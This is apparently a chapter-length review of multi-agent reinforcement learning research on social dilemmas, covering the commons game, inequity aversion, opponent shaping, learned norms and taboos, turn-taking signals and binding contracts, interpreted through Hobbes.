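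The agents still faced a social dilemma, because each gained by fighting even though the group would have done better with less of it. The researchers showed this with a Schelling diagram, named after Thomas Schelling, which plots what agents earn under each of two policies as the number choosing each one changes. Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that didn't, whatever the mix. Yet the average return for the whole group was highest when seven agents did not use it.

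In Hobbes's terms this is a state of war, though a fairly prosperous one. Apples in the commons game grow without being planted, so conflict cannot make the agents give up farming. A game in which food depended on earlier labour would be a harder test.

The agents also started every episode with a full orchard, so they had repeated chances to learn from depleting it. About 600 episodes passed between the start of the depletion and the start of the recovery, whereas a village that strips its only pasture can't keep starting over with a full one.

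### Territory and inequality

An agent that can keep others away has a reason to spare its apples, because it will be the one to pick them later. Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents would discover this by letting only one of the twelve fire. That agent learned to guard a small part of the map and harvest it sustainably, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest. The armed agent moved less than the others and collected more.

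This affects the apples much as private property would, but the other agents stayed away because of the beam, and nothing suggests they accepted anyone's claim to the apples. People sometimes reach a similar arrangement with less force. Perolat and colleagues cite an experiment by Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom in which participants harvesting a similar shared resource often divided it into separate territories and cooperated on that basis.

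When all twelve agents could fire, the layout of the map affected how equal their rewards were. The researchers built maps with walled regions and varied how easy each region was to defend. Inequality was greatest where each region had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally productive, but if one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first didn't give an agent that advantage.

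These agents had identical abilities, so they started with the rough equality Hobbes assumed, but a narrow entrance was enough to make them unequal.

Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource, without the bargaining and appeals to officials that people use. Their evidence supports this if "manage" means keeping the resource alive. The agents had no way to make offers or promises, so the experiment could not have produced a social contract.

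### Attempts to repeat the recovery

Researchers still use these games and measures. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test worlds for learning agents, uses Schelling diagrams to show what cooperators and defectors earn. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies four social measures from Perolat and colleagues to policies that language models write for Gathering. Newer experiments have reproduced the depletion far more reliably than the recovery.

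Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the original pattern with deep Q-learning, the method Perolat and colleagues had used, though they show only a single run. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts an agent's policy directly from recent experience. The PPO agents stripped the orchard and never recovered, even with longer training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that once every agent is greedy, PPO has only greedy behaviour to learn from, whereas deep Q-learning also reuses stored experience from earlier play.

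The number of agents also matters. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained PPO agents in a similar orchard and added them one at a time. With two to four agents, the apples kept growing in all five runs. With five to seven, harvests collapsed. An agent harvesting alone collected more than any larger group did in total. The researchers' explanation is that an agent in a larger group suffers less of the harm from its own overharvesting. The agents recovered only after the researchers made them share much of their reward with one another, which is one of several ways to add social motives.

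Changing the learning method can't explain every failure. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten agents with deep Q-learning and gave them a beam. Without the reputation system the study was designed to test, the return per agent, averaged over ten runs, peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The average time of collection dropped from about step 480 to step 260. Neither average recovered, although training continued well past the point at which Perolat and colleagues saw a recovery. Wu's agents could see only five squares in each direction, while the earlier agents could see 20 squares ahead. The shorter range may have made it harder for Wu's agents to spot and drive off rivals.

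These studies suggest that depletion is the usual result when many self-interested learners share an orchard. The violent recovery seems to depend on the algorithm and the details of the world. None of the three repeated the experiments with walled maps, so the finding about geography and inequality still rests mainly on the 2017 work.

### Survival without rewards or resets

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed environment resets and rewards assigned by a designer, neither of which exists in nature. They used neuroevolution, in which neural networks mutate randomly from parent to child and persist when the agents carrying them survive and reproduce.

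Their world is a grid of 400 by 200 squares with 330 agents at the start. The simulation runs for a million steps, and the program never resets the food or the population. An agent starts with 3 units of energy, burns 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each piece of food, so one piece lasts 40 steps. An agent that stays out of energy for 200 steps dies, and none lives past 650 steps. An agent that keeps its energy up for 140 steps produces a child on the same square, with a slightly altered copy of the parent's network. Food spreads mainly from existing food, but a little also appears at random, so a bare area can recover.

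In the run that Hamon and colleagues analyse most closely, the population grew and ate until most of the map was bare. From about step 200,000, some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they came across, while others stayed close to a patch of food and let it spread instead of eating it all at once.

To check that this was real restraint, the researchers put 50 of the evolved agents, each alone, into small test worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the agents could reproduce, and so were soon no longer alone, they ate more at first. They then slowed down again and spread out, often staying near food without eating it.

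The agents could only move or stay still, so they could not have saved their food supply by attacking one another, as the agents in the commons game did. But Hamon and colleagues had to tune the world to keep it stable, and even then restraint lasted in only one of five runs. The population collapsed in three runs, and in the other, the agents survived but cleared nearly all the patches, and most became travellers. The results show that survival pressure can lead to lasting restraint, but give little indication of how likely that is.

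Hamon and colleagues raised the possibility that restraint in that run may also have been a way of helping relatives, since a child is born where its parent lives and may eat the food its parent leaves. Members of the same group later tested a more direct form of help. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), agents could transfer energy to a neighbour. An agent could see which neighbours were infants and which were its own offspring, but it gained nothing for itself by feeding a neighbour.

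W. D. Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology predicts that a gene for such help will spread if rb > c, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is how much the recipient gains and *c* is how much the helper loses. A child here is almost a copy of its single parent, so *r* is close to 1 and feeding should spread when food helps the child's survival more than the parent's. Taylor-Davies and colleagues made life harder for infants in three ways, including letting them draw less energy from each meal, and ran every setting 20 times.

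Agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more, when being fed did more to lengthen an infant's life. This benefit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between runs in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale). Hiding from agents which infants were their own weakened the link between benefit and feeding. In a separate test, having infants born at random places on the map weakened it more, since parents' help had reached their own young largely because the young were nearby.

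## Reinforcement learners given social motives or taught to anticipate each other

In the commons game, selfish learners kept their orchard alive only by removing one another from it. To get more peaceful results, some researchers add a social motive to the agents' rewards. Others leave the rewards selfish and change how the agents learn or whom they learn against. Adding a social motive builds in more of the cooperation being tested for than creating conditions in which agents benefit from returning favours.

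### Why selfish learners settle on defection

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) identify two obstacles to cooperation among agents harvesting apples. One is the delay between the immediate reward for overharvesting and the later harm, which falls on everyone, as it does with groundwater. The other is that restraint helps only if several agents learn it together, since a lone cooperator leaves more apples for the rest.

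The other agents' learning also makes the benefits of restraint harder to detect than the reward for picking an apple, which arrives every time. The others are trying random actions and changing their policies, so an agent that spares a patch may later find it full or bare for reasons unrelated to its own choice.

Noise doesn't fully explain why learners defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, calculating the exact effect of each policy change on an agent's long-run reward. The learners still ended up defecting, because each treated its partner's policy as fixed and so ignored how its own behaviour affected what the partner learned.

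In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) use simple algebra to show why such learners initially move toward defection. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by a larger amount *b*. Let *r* be the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the agent defects. Each extra act of cooperation then loses the agent *c* and brings back *rb* on average, so it raises the agent's payoff only if *r* > *c*/*b*. Tit for tat has an *r* of 1, but random strategies average 0, and if *c* is half of *b*, only about one in eight of them has an *r* high enough to make cooperating worthwhile.

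Baker (2020) points out in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* that a learner trained against tit for tat learns to cooperate. But learners that start out acting randomly seldom meet such a partner, and they teach each other to defect before one can appear.

### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they are behind or ahead. Hughes and colleagues built this dislike into the reward of learning agents. On each step, agent *i* receives

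uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its ordinary reward on that step, *N* is the number of agents, and eᵢ is a running total of its rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, which the researchers loosely call envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, or guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, and the main experiments tested envious and guilty agents separately.

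Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have 6 each. On a step when nobody picks an apple, a guilty leader receives −(0.05/4) × (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = −0.2. An envious agent with 6 receives −(5/4) × 4 = −5. The guilt penalty recurs on every step while the gap lasts, so five steps at the same gap would cancel the reward of 1 from an apple.

Hughes and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if someone removes waste from a separate body of water. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. Harvest resembles the commons game, except that the beam fines its target 50 points instead of removing it. The agent that fires loses 1 point for each hit.

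In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a total reward well above that of selfish agents, and two of the five regularly removed large amounts of waste. A guilty agent can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for others. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent that stays in the field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest the pattern reversed, with guilt helping a little and envy much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. The envious agent fined the others when they overharvested, which gave them an immediate reason to stop. The apples lasted longer, but the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

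The researchers also found that the benefits disappeared when they delayed the envy and guilt penalties. This supports their view that these motives work by turning a distant loss into an immediate one.

Little of this cooperation is spontaneous in the sense used here, as a simpler test shows. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, with all the apples in one of them. The agent with the apples could press a button to send the remaining apples to the other agent. Selfish agents never pressed it, but guilty agents often did because they were rewarded for it, even though it could only reduce the number of apples they collected. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, and groups did well in Cleanup only when most of their members were guilty agents.

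Defenders of this approach can reply that people don't start out purely selfish either. In the dictator game, where a volunteer decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger, most give between 10% and 50%. If evolution gave humans a sense of fairness, agents that have one are a reasonable model of humans. I think this defends the experiment well, but it changes the question from how agents came to cooperate to how they came to care about fairness. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether evolving learners would acquire such a motive. The agents that Taylor-Davies and colleagues evolved fed their neighbours unrewarded, but they favoured their own offspring, which is very different from being fair to strangers.

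### Rewards for influencing others

A motive can also be social without valuing what others get. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for changing what others do. After agent A acts, the program compares the probabilities of agent B's next actions with what they would have been on average had A acted differently. The larger the difference, the larger A's bonus. If A's action raises the probability that B turns left from an average of 0.5 to 0.9, the usual formula gives A a bonus of about 0.37.

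In one test, an agent could either free another agent from a box or eat from an endless supply of apples. Ordinary selfish agents never opened the box, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, because freeing a trapped agent changes its behaviour a great deal. In Cleanup, one agent with this reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. The other agents could then tell from its movements whether there were apples in places they couldn't see.

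Jaques and colleagues compared their agents' total reward in Cleanup and Harvest with that of selfish agents and with the earlier results for inequity aversion.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Averse to inequity | 275 | 750 |
| Rewarded for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Rewarded for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Rewarded for influence, as predicted by the agent's own model of others | 392 | 588 |

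No version was best in both games. The researchers also reported scores from the best settings they found, so their choice of weight for the influence reward partly favoured cooperation. Still, the reward does not include other agents' welfare, so the cooperation was more spontaneous than in the results for guilt. The researchers acknowledge that the reward does not guarantee cooperation. An agent could also earn it by frightening its neighbours away from an orchard.

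### Populations with mixed motives

The agents described so far that had a social motive mostly had the same one. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent its own *social value orientation*, a term from psychology for how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others, and expressed it as an angle. An agent at 0° pursues only its own reward, one at 45° aims for the others to get as much on average as it does, and one at 90° aims for all the reward to go to others. The further the actual division is from an agent's angle, the more the program deducts from its reward.

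The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In uniform populations all agents had the same angle, and in mixed ones the angles varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward for some of these populations. The figures in brackets are equality, measured as in the commons game.

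| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

Populations of pure altruists collected many apples but divided them very unequally. Some agents had to take the apples even though all of them wanted others to have them, and a few specialised in taking while the rest served them. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity avoids this problem. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the median agent earned 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

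But the experiment had no uniform population at 75°, so the advantage may come largely from being generous without being completely selfless. At 45°, where the table allows a direct comparison, mixing made little difference. Within the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average was high but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

The designers built in the concern for others, but the agents learned for themselves how to act on it. The more generous agents left the last apple in a patch more often, kept further away from one another, and went to clean before the apples ran out.

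### Anticipating what a partner will learn

Foerster and colleagues kept the rewards selfish and changed the learning rule. In their method, LOLA, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect its partner's next learning step. Later researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

Let a single number *x* describe A's policy and *y* describe B's, and let V_A and V_B be their expected long-run rewards. An ordinary learner A changes *x* in proportion to ∂V_A/∂x, the effect of *x* on A's own reward when *y* is fixed. A LOLA learner computes a different update in three steps.

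1. It predicts that B will change *y* by Δy = η × ∂V_B/∂y, where η is B's assumed learning speed.
2. It estimates its reward after that change as V_A + Δy × ∂V_A/∂y.
3. It works out how changing *x* would affect this estimate, including the effect of *x* on Δy.

The resulting change in *x* is proportional to

∂V_A/∂x + η × (∂V_A/∂y) × (∂²V_B/∂x∂y)

The second part is new. Suppose *x* is how reliably A returns cooperation and *y* is how often B cooperates. A gains when B cooperates more, so ∂V_A/∂y is positive. The more reliably A returns cooperation, the more B gains from cooperating, so ∂²V_B/∂x∂y is also positive. A therefore has a reason to return cooperation more reliably, even when doing so reduces its immediate reward.

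In the experiments, mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gave each −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the result of constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and the researchers classed 81% of their play as tit for tat. When LOLA met an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than ordinary learners did with each other, but LOLA gained more.

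The researchers then tried LOLA in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each agent owns one colour. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, but its owner loses 2 points if the other agent takes it. Ordinary learners picked up coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

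*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which discusses surprising results in AI research, describes such work as a spontaneous rediscovery of strategies from game theory. The reciprocity was spontaneous, since nobody programmed tit for tat or rewarded an agent for its partner's success. But LOLA's designers built in the foresight and, in the basic version, gave each agent access to its partner's policy. *COLA* (2022) explains that this foresight rests on a false assumption when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner that it can shape without being shaped in return.

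The problem LOLA addresses also affects language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training made models from several families greedier. A shaping method called Advantage Alignment instead taught them to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and they resisted even agents trained to exploit them.

### Not knowing who is a friend

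Baker, at OpenAI, used an ordinary learning rule and, at the start of each training episode, divided the agents into random groups whose members shared reward to varying degrees. Each agent then got unreliable information about who shared with whom, and some agents got better information than others. An agent that couldn't tell whether its partner shared reward with it had to judge by what the partner did.

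Once the agents were trained, Baker removed the reward sharing and the uncertainty and had them play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. They cooperated with each other and defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. Agents trained only on selfish rewards defected throughout. Agents that all received the same unreliable indications also learned to defect, so the uneven information was essential. In a version with three agents, some learned to treat a stranger according to how they had seen it treat others, a simple form of reputation.

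Baker also built a survival game, Oasis. Three agents lose 1 unit of health per step and share a food source that restores between 2.1 and 2.7 units per step in total, enough for two of them. An attack takes 5 units from its target. An agent whose health runs out loses 100 points of reward and sits out for 100 steps. Under selfish training, all three agents died often and at fairly similar rates. With randomised loyalties there were fewer deaths, and a single agent accounted for up to 90% of those in an episode. The other two had formed an alliance and were mostly keeping it away from the food.

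The agents cooperated, but in the way Hobbes expected of people in the state of nature, by joining forces against someone else. No agreement could have kept all three agents healthy for long on that much food. The alliances also formed slowly, and training ran to millions of episodes.

The agents were selfish when Baker tested them, but they had learned their habits while sharing rewards. The test doesn't show whether those habits would survive long further training on selfish rewards alone. In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker found that randomly sharing rewards was enough and that uncertainty made no difference, so in those games the shared reward seems to account for most of the effect.

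### Training against varied partners

The newest experiments use neither shared rewards nor a built-in model of how the partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma games. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. Its network could remember the whole game so far, so it could adjust to a partner during play.

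In results averaged over ten training runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, the learners fell into mutual defection. The same happened when they kept the fixed strategies but told each agent who its partner was. The agents therefore needed both a variety of partners and a reason to work out whom they were playing.

The explanation for this result involves extortion and builds on *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). Weis and colleagues tested it in stages. Agents that faced only random strategies learned to find the best reply during a game. This made them open to extortion, in which a partner makes cooperation their best reply but keeps the larger share of the gains. New agents trained against them learned to extort them. When two extortioners then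 trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative. With one of the two learning algorithms, however, some of these pairs later went back to defecting.

This is a stronger case of spontaneous cooperation than the earlier ones because the rewards were selfish and the random strategies were no more likely to return cooperation than to do the opposite. But the designers chose the mixture of partners, and cooperation failed without it. They also relied on small networks treating 100 rounds as if the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to defect near the last round.

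Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had a computer search for the learning rule itself. The search gave 40% of the weight to matches between copies of the rule, 40% to matches against ordinary learners, and 10% each to matches against partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The finished rule uses only an agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods, and also the highest when playing against itself. The second result was not entirely spontaneous, because in matches between copies the search credited both agents with their average payoff, which rewarded joint success.

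Wolfe and Plotkin produced cooperation without giving agents foresight or a special set of partners. They simulated 2,500 selfish agents, each playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against all the others and adjusting its strategy in whatever direction most improved its own payoff. A strategy had two parts, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the chance of forgiving a defection. The agents all ended up defecting when they learned at the same speed, but when their speeds varied widely around the same average, they settled on a generous form of tit for tat, which returns cooperation almost every time and forgives about half of all defections.

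In both cases the agents first became unforgiving. When learning speeds differed, the slow learners that had started out reliably returning cooperation had not yet changed much, and there were enough of them that the others did better by cooperating. When all the agents learned at the same speed, too few still reliably returned cooperation to have this effect.

The designers built less into this result than into any of the others, supplying only differences in learning speed. But the agents' task was easy because they could calculate exactly which change would help them against the whole population, and none of them could starve. Under survival pressure, the slow learners might die before the others began to cooperate.

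## Punishment, rules, contracts and trade among reinforcement learners

Tit for tat works between two players, but larger human groups usually rely on rules and on punishments aimed at the offender. Learning agents can acquire something similar. However, someone has to give something up to enforce the rules, and in most of these experiments the designers made sure that someone would.

### Who pays for punishment

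Suppose five agents share an orchard and one of them overharvests, so each of the other four loses one apple. Any of the four could stop it with a fine, but chasing and hitting the offender would take time in which the punisher could have harvested two apples. The group would gain, because the fine would save four apples and only two would go unharvested. But the punisher would save only one apple and lose two, so each of the four does better if another agent punishes, and the offender may go unpunished.

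Punishment can solve a social dilemma, but deciding who will punish is a social dilemma too. This *second-order problem* of punishment is why vengefulness declined in Axelrod's norms game.

The learners described so far that used a beam had something to gain from it. In the commons game, hitting a rival left more apples for the attacker. Envious agents in Harvest fined others at a loss to themselves, but the designers had built inequity aversion into their rewards. It therefore helps to check what agents gain from enforcing a rule and who provides that gain.

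### A pointless taboo

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how agents learn to enforce and obey an existing rule. The designers rewarded agents for punishing violations.

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, look for berries of many colours. Berries are plentiful and worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 steps after an agent eats the berry, and every berry the agent eats from then on is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one caused the harm.

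Each agent could also fire a beam that took 20 points from its user and 35 from its target. The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. The second made the poisonous berry taboo, so an agent that ate it changed colour to the other agents but couldn't see the change itself. Any agent that hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The third added the same taboo on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a "silly rule".

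The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the effects of the poison. Adding a second, pointless taboo helped further. Agents with two taboos broke them more often at first, since twice as many berries were forbidden, but later ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only one taboo.

Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing and obeying rules. Agents use the same skills to recognise, chase and hit a marked agent whichever berry it ate, but they have to learn to avoid each colour of taboo berry separately. The pointless taboo gave agents more offenders to practise on, so they became better at punishing. Once punishment was quick and reliable, agents could more easily learn which berries led to it.

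The order of events fits this explanation. Punishments of marked agents first rose, then fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries. Among the 15 populations with only the important taboo, those that punished more often early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker with both taboos (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

The researchers also took agents out of training and put each in a room with only a single berry or a marked agent. Those trained with both taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked agent more. This is better evidence than the correlations, because no other learning agents could influence the result.

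The pointless taboo benefited the group only temporarily. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, total reward was clearly higher with the taboo only in the fourth and fifth, and less certainly in the sixth. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), suggests that the burden of maintaining a useless rule may later cancel out its advantage.

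Each successful punishment moves 35 points from the offender to the punisher, who loses 20 points for punishing. The group's total falls by 20, but the punisher gains 15, which removes the second-order problem. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a public official could declare acts unlawful and private citizens could then take an outlaw's property. The comparison is fair for a society that already has laws and rewards for enforcing them, but it doesn't explain how a group in a state of nature would get either. The 2021 manuscript acknowledges that the experiment did not show norms emerging.

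*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already given a different argument for pointless rules. In its simulations, agents must judge whether enough of their group will punish violations. Pointless rules that impose little burden give them more chances to find out. When agents lost confidence in the punishers without good reason, groups with many such rules kept more of their members and were less likely to collapse.

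### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) made every punishment public so that the agents could decide for themselves what counts as an offence.

Each agent has a *classifier*, a neural network that takes a scene as input and estimates the probability that a group member in that position would punish the agent in view. No behaviour is defined as wrong at the start, and the classifier learns from every occasion in the episode when one agent could have hit another with a beam, whether or not it did.

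The designers then reward agents for punishing in line with their group. An agent that fires at another receives a bonus α if its classifier puts the chance that the group would punish the target at 50% or more, and loses β if the estimate is lower. In the main experiments, β was twice as large as α. For example, if the classifier gives an 80% chance that the group would punish an idle neighbour and a 10% chance that it would punish a hard-working one, the agent gains α for hitting the idle neighbour and loses β for hitting the hard-working one.

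Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In the first, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and berries of each colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers. Everyone gains if the group concentrates on one colour, but half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting also takes time away from eating. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, where apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one type. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and grey usually means it has been eating without working.

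The researchers compared these agents with ordinary learners that had neither the classifier's guidance nor the bonus. In 20 runs of the planting game, when agents had the classifier, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and the group earned a higher total reward than ordinary learners did. The improvement was also clear in ten runs of the cleaning game. These totals include the harm from punishments but not the artificial bonus.

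The agents did better than ordinary learners even though they fired about as often in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game. They differed in whom they hit. In the planting game, they were more likely to punish idle agents and those planting the second most common colour than those planting the dominant one, which gave agents a reason to go along with the majority.

Some groups settled on blue, although every agent preferred red or green. If agents happened to plant blue and punish idlers early in training, the classifiers learned that pattern and the bonus strengthened it. This is good evidence that the designers did not choose the content of the norm, and it shows that agents can enforce a norm that none of them would have picked.

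The agents therefore chose the norm on their own, but their motive to enforce it came from the bonus the designers gave them. The bonus solves the second-order problem by compensating agents for the time they spend punishing. The designers also decided which acts counted as punishment and made agents' recent work visible. Agents that could learn only from punishments they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with public information.

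The norm also needed outside help to last. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they suggest that once nobody breaks a rule, the classifier receives no new examples of the offence and may stop classifying it as one. If so, the norm's success helped to undo it, as happened with the metanorm in Galan and Izquierdo's long runs.

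### Taking turns by a shared signal

Agents can sometimes share a resource without punishing anyone. In a summary of the taboo study for general readers, Köster and colleagues mention another experiment in which agents learned to take turns cleaning a river, as human players did. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, studied whether something as simple as a calendar could help agents take turns at a fishery.

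At each step, every agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1. If *E* is the total effort, *s* the current stock of fish and *S* the level at which an unfished stock would settle, the agents catch

E × s/(2S)

fish, or the whole stock if the formula gives more than that. The fish they leave then multiply. In one setting with four agents, *S* was about 1.58. At full effort the agents would catch 4/3.16, or about 127%, of the stock, which means that they would empty the fishery in one step. Even when overfishing doesn't destroy the stock, it makes later fishing less productive, because the same effort catches fewer fish.

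Each agent sees only its own last effort and catch, not the stock or what the other agents are doing. The researchers also gave the agents a number that repeats in a fixed cycle, like the days of the week. The number has nothing to do with the fish, and nobody told the agents how to use it.

When the signal cycled through four numbers, two of the four agents learned to fish on the first and third and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In another example, two agents with a three-number signal took turns fishing on the first two numbers, and neither fished on the third.

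Danassis and colleagues repeated each experiment eight times with groups of up to 64 agents. On average, the signal gave the agents a 46% wider range of conditions in which they could avoid destroying the stock, and it raised the total catch by 258%. The average increase in catch includes very large gains in settings where agents without a signal destroyed the fishery. When fish were plentiful, the improvement fell below 10%.

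This convention arose from learning, and it is more useful than agreeing on a word because it helps with a social dilemma. The rota resembles the one that fishers used at Alanya, except that a fisher there could defend the day's spot. Danassis and colleagues' agents had no way to punish an agent that fished on every number, and such an agent might catch more for a while. The experiment shows that agents can learn a rota together, but not that the rota would last if one of them ignored it. The result also depended on the learning method, since agents using another algorithm, DDPG, never learned to fish sustainably, with or without the signal.

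### Contracts that nobody can break

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if every other agent accepts it. Agents can then still take any action, but the software changes their rewards as the contract specifies.

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a contract requires a defector to pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table lists A's payoff first.

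| What the agents do | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without the contract, when A cooperates, B gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so B does better by defecting. With the contract, when A cooperates, B gets −1.5 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. When A defects, B gets −2 by defecting and −1.5 by cooperating. Cooperation is now better for B whatever A does, and the same is true for A. Both also have a reason to sign, since each expects −2 without the contract and −1 with it.

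Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If agents can see the full state of the game and one of them can propose any contract within certain limits on payment size, then every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* produces the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

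The theorem doesn't guarantee a fair division. A contract can also include a payment for signing. In the example, cooperation raises the total from −4 to −2, and B would get −2 if it refused. A can therefore ask B to pay almost 1 for the contract, leaving B with slightly more than −2 and A with nearly 0. In the equilibrium, the proposer takes the whole gain. The researchers show that the total reward may fall short of the maximum if several agents can make proposals, even though that might seem fairer.

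In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents played simple games as well as Harvest and Cleanup. A contract could set a payment for taking an apple where few others grew nearby in Harvest, or for each piece of waste removed in Cleanup. Agents with contracts earned much more in total than selfish agents in nearly all these games. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and selfish agents did best. In the more complex games, agents with contracts usually matched or beat a single controller trained to maximise everyone's reward, but to do so they had to practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept.

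Agents that could give reward to one another but could not commit themselves in advance did little better than selfish ones in the simple games, even though their gifts could be as large as the contract payments. Giving reward to a partner that has already cooperated only reduces the giver's own reward, so a selfish agent doesn't do it. The contracts worked because they were binding, which fits Hobbes's argument that agreements need enforcement.

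In these experiments, the software enforces contracts, as a sovereign would. Christoffersen and colleagues say there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because the payments happen automatically. The agents decide on their own to sign, but their later behaviour can't show whether they would keep a promise. Unlike a government, the software also enforces contracts for free and without mistakes.

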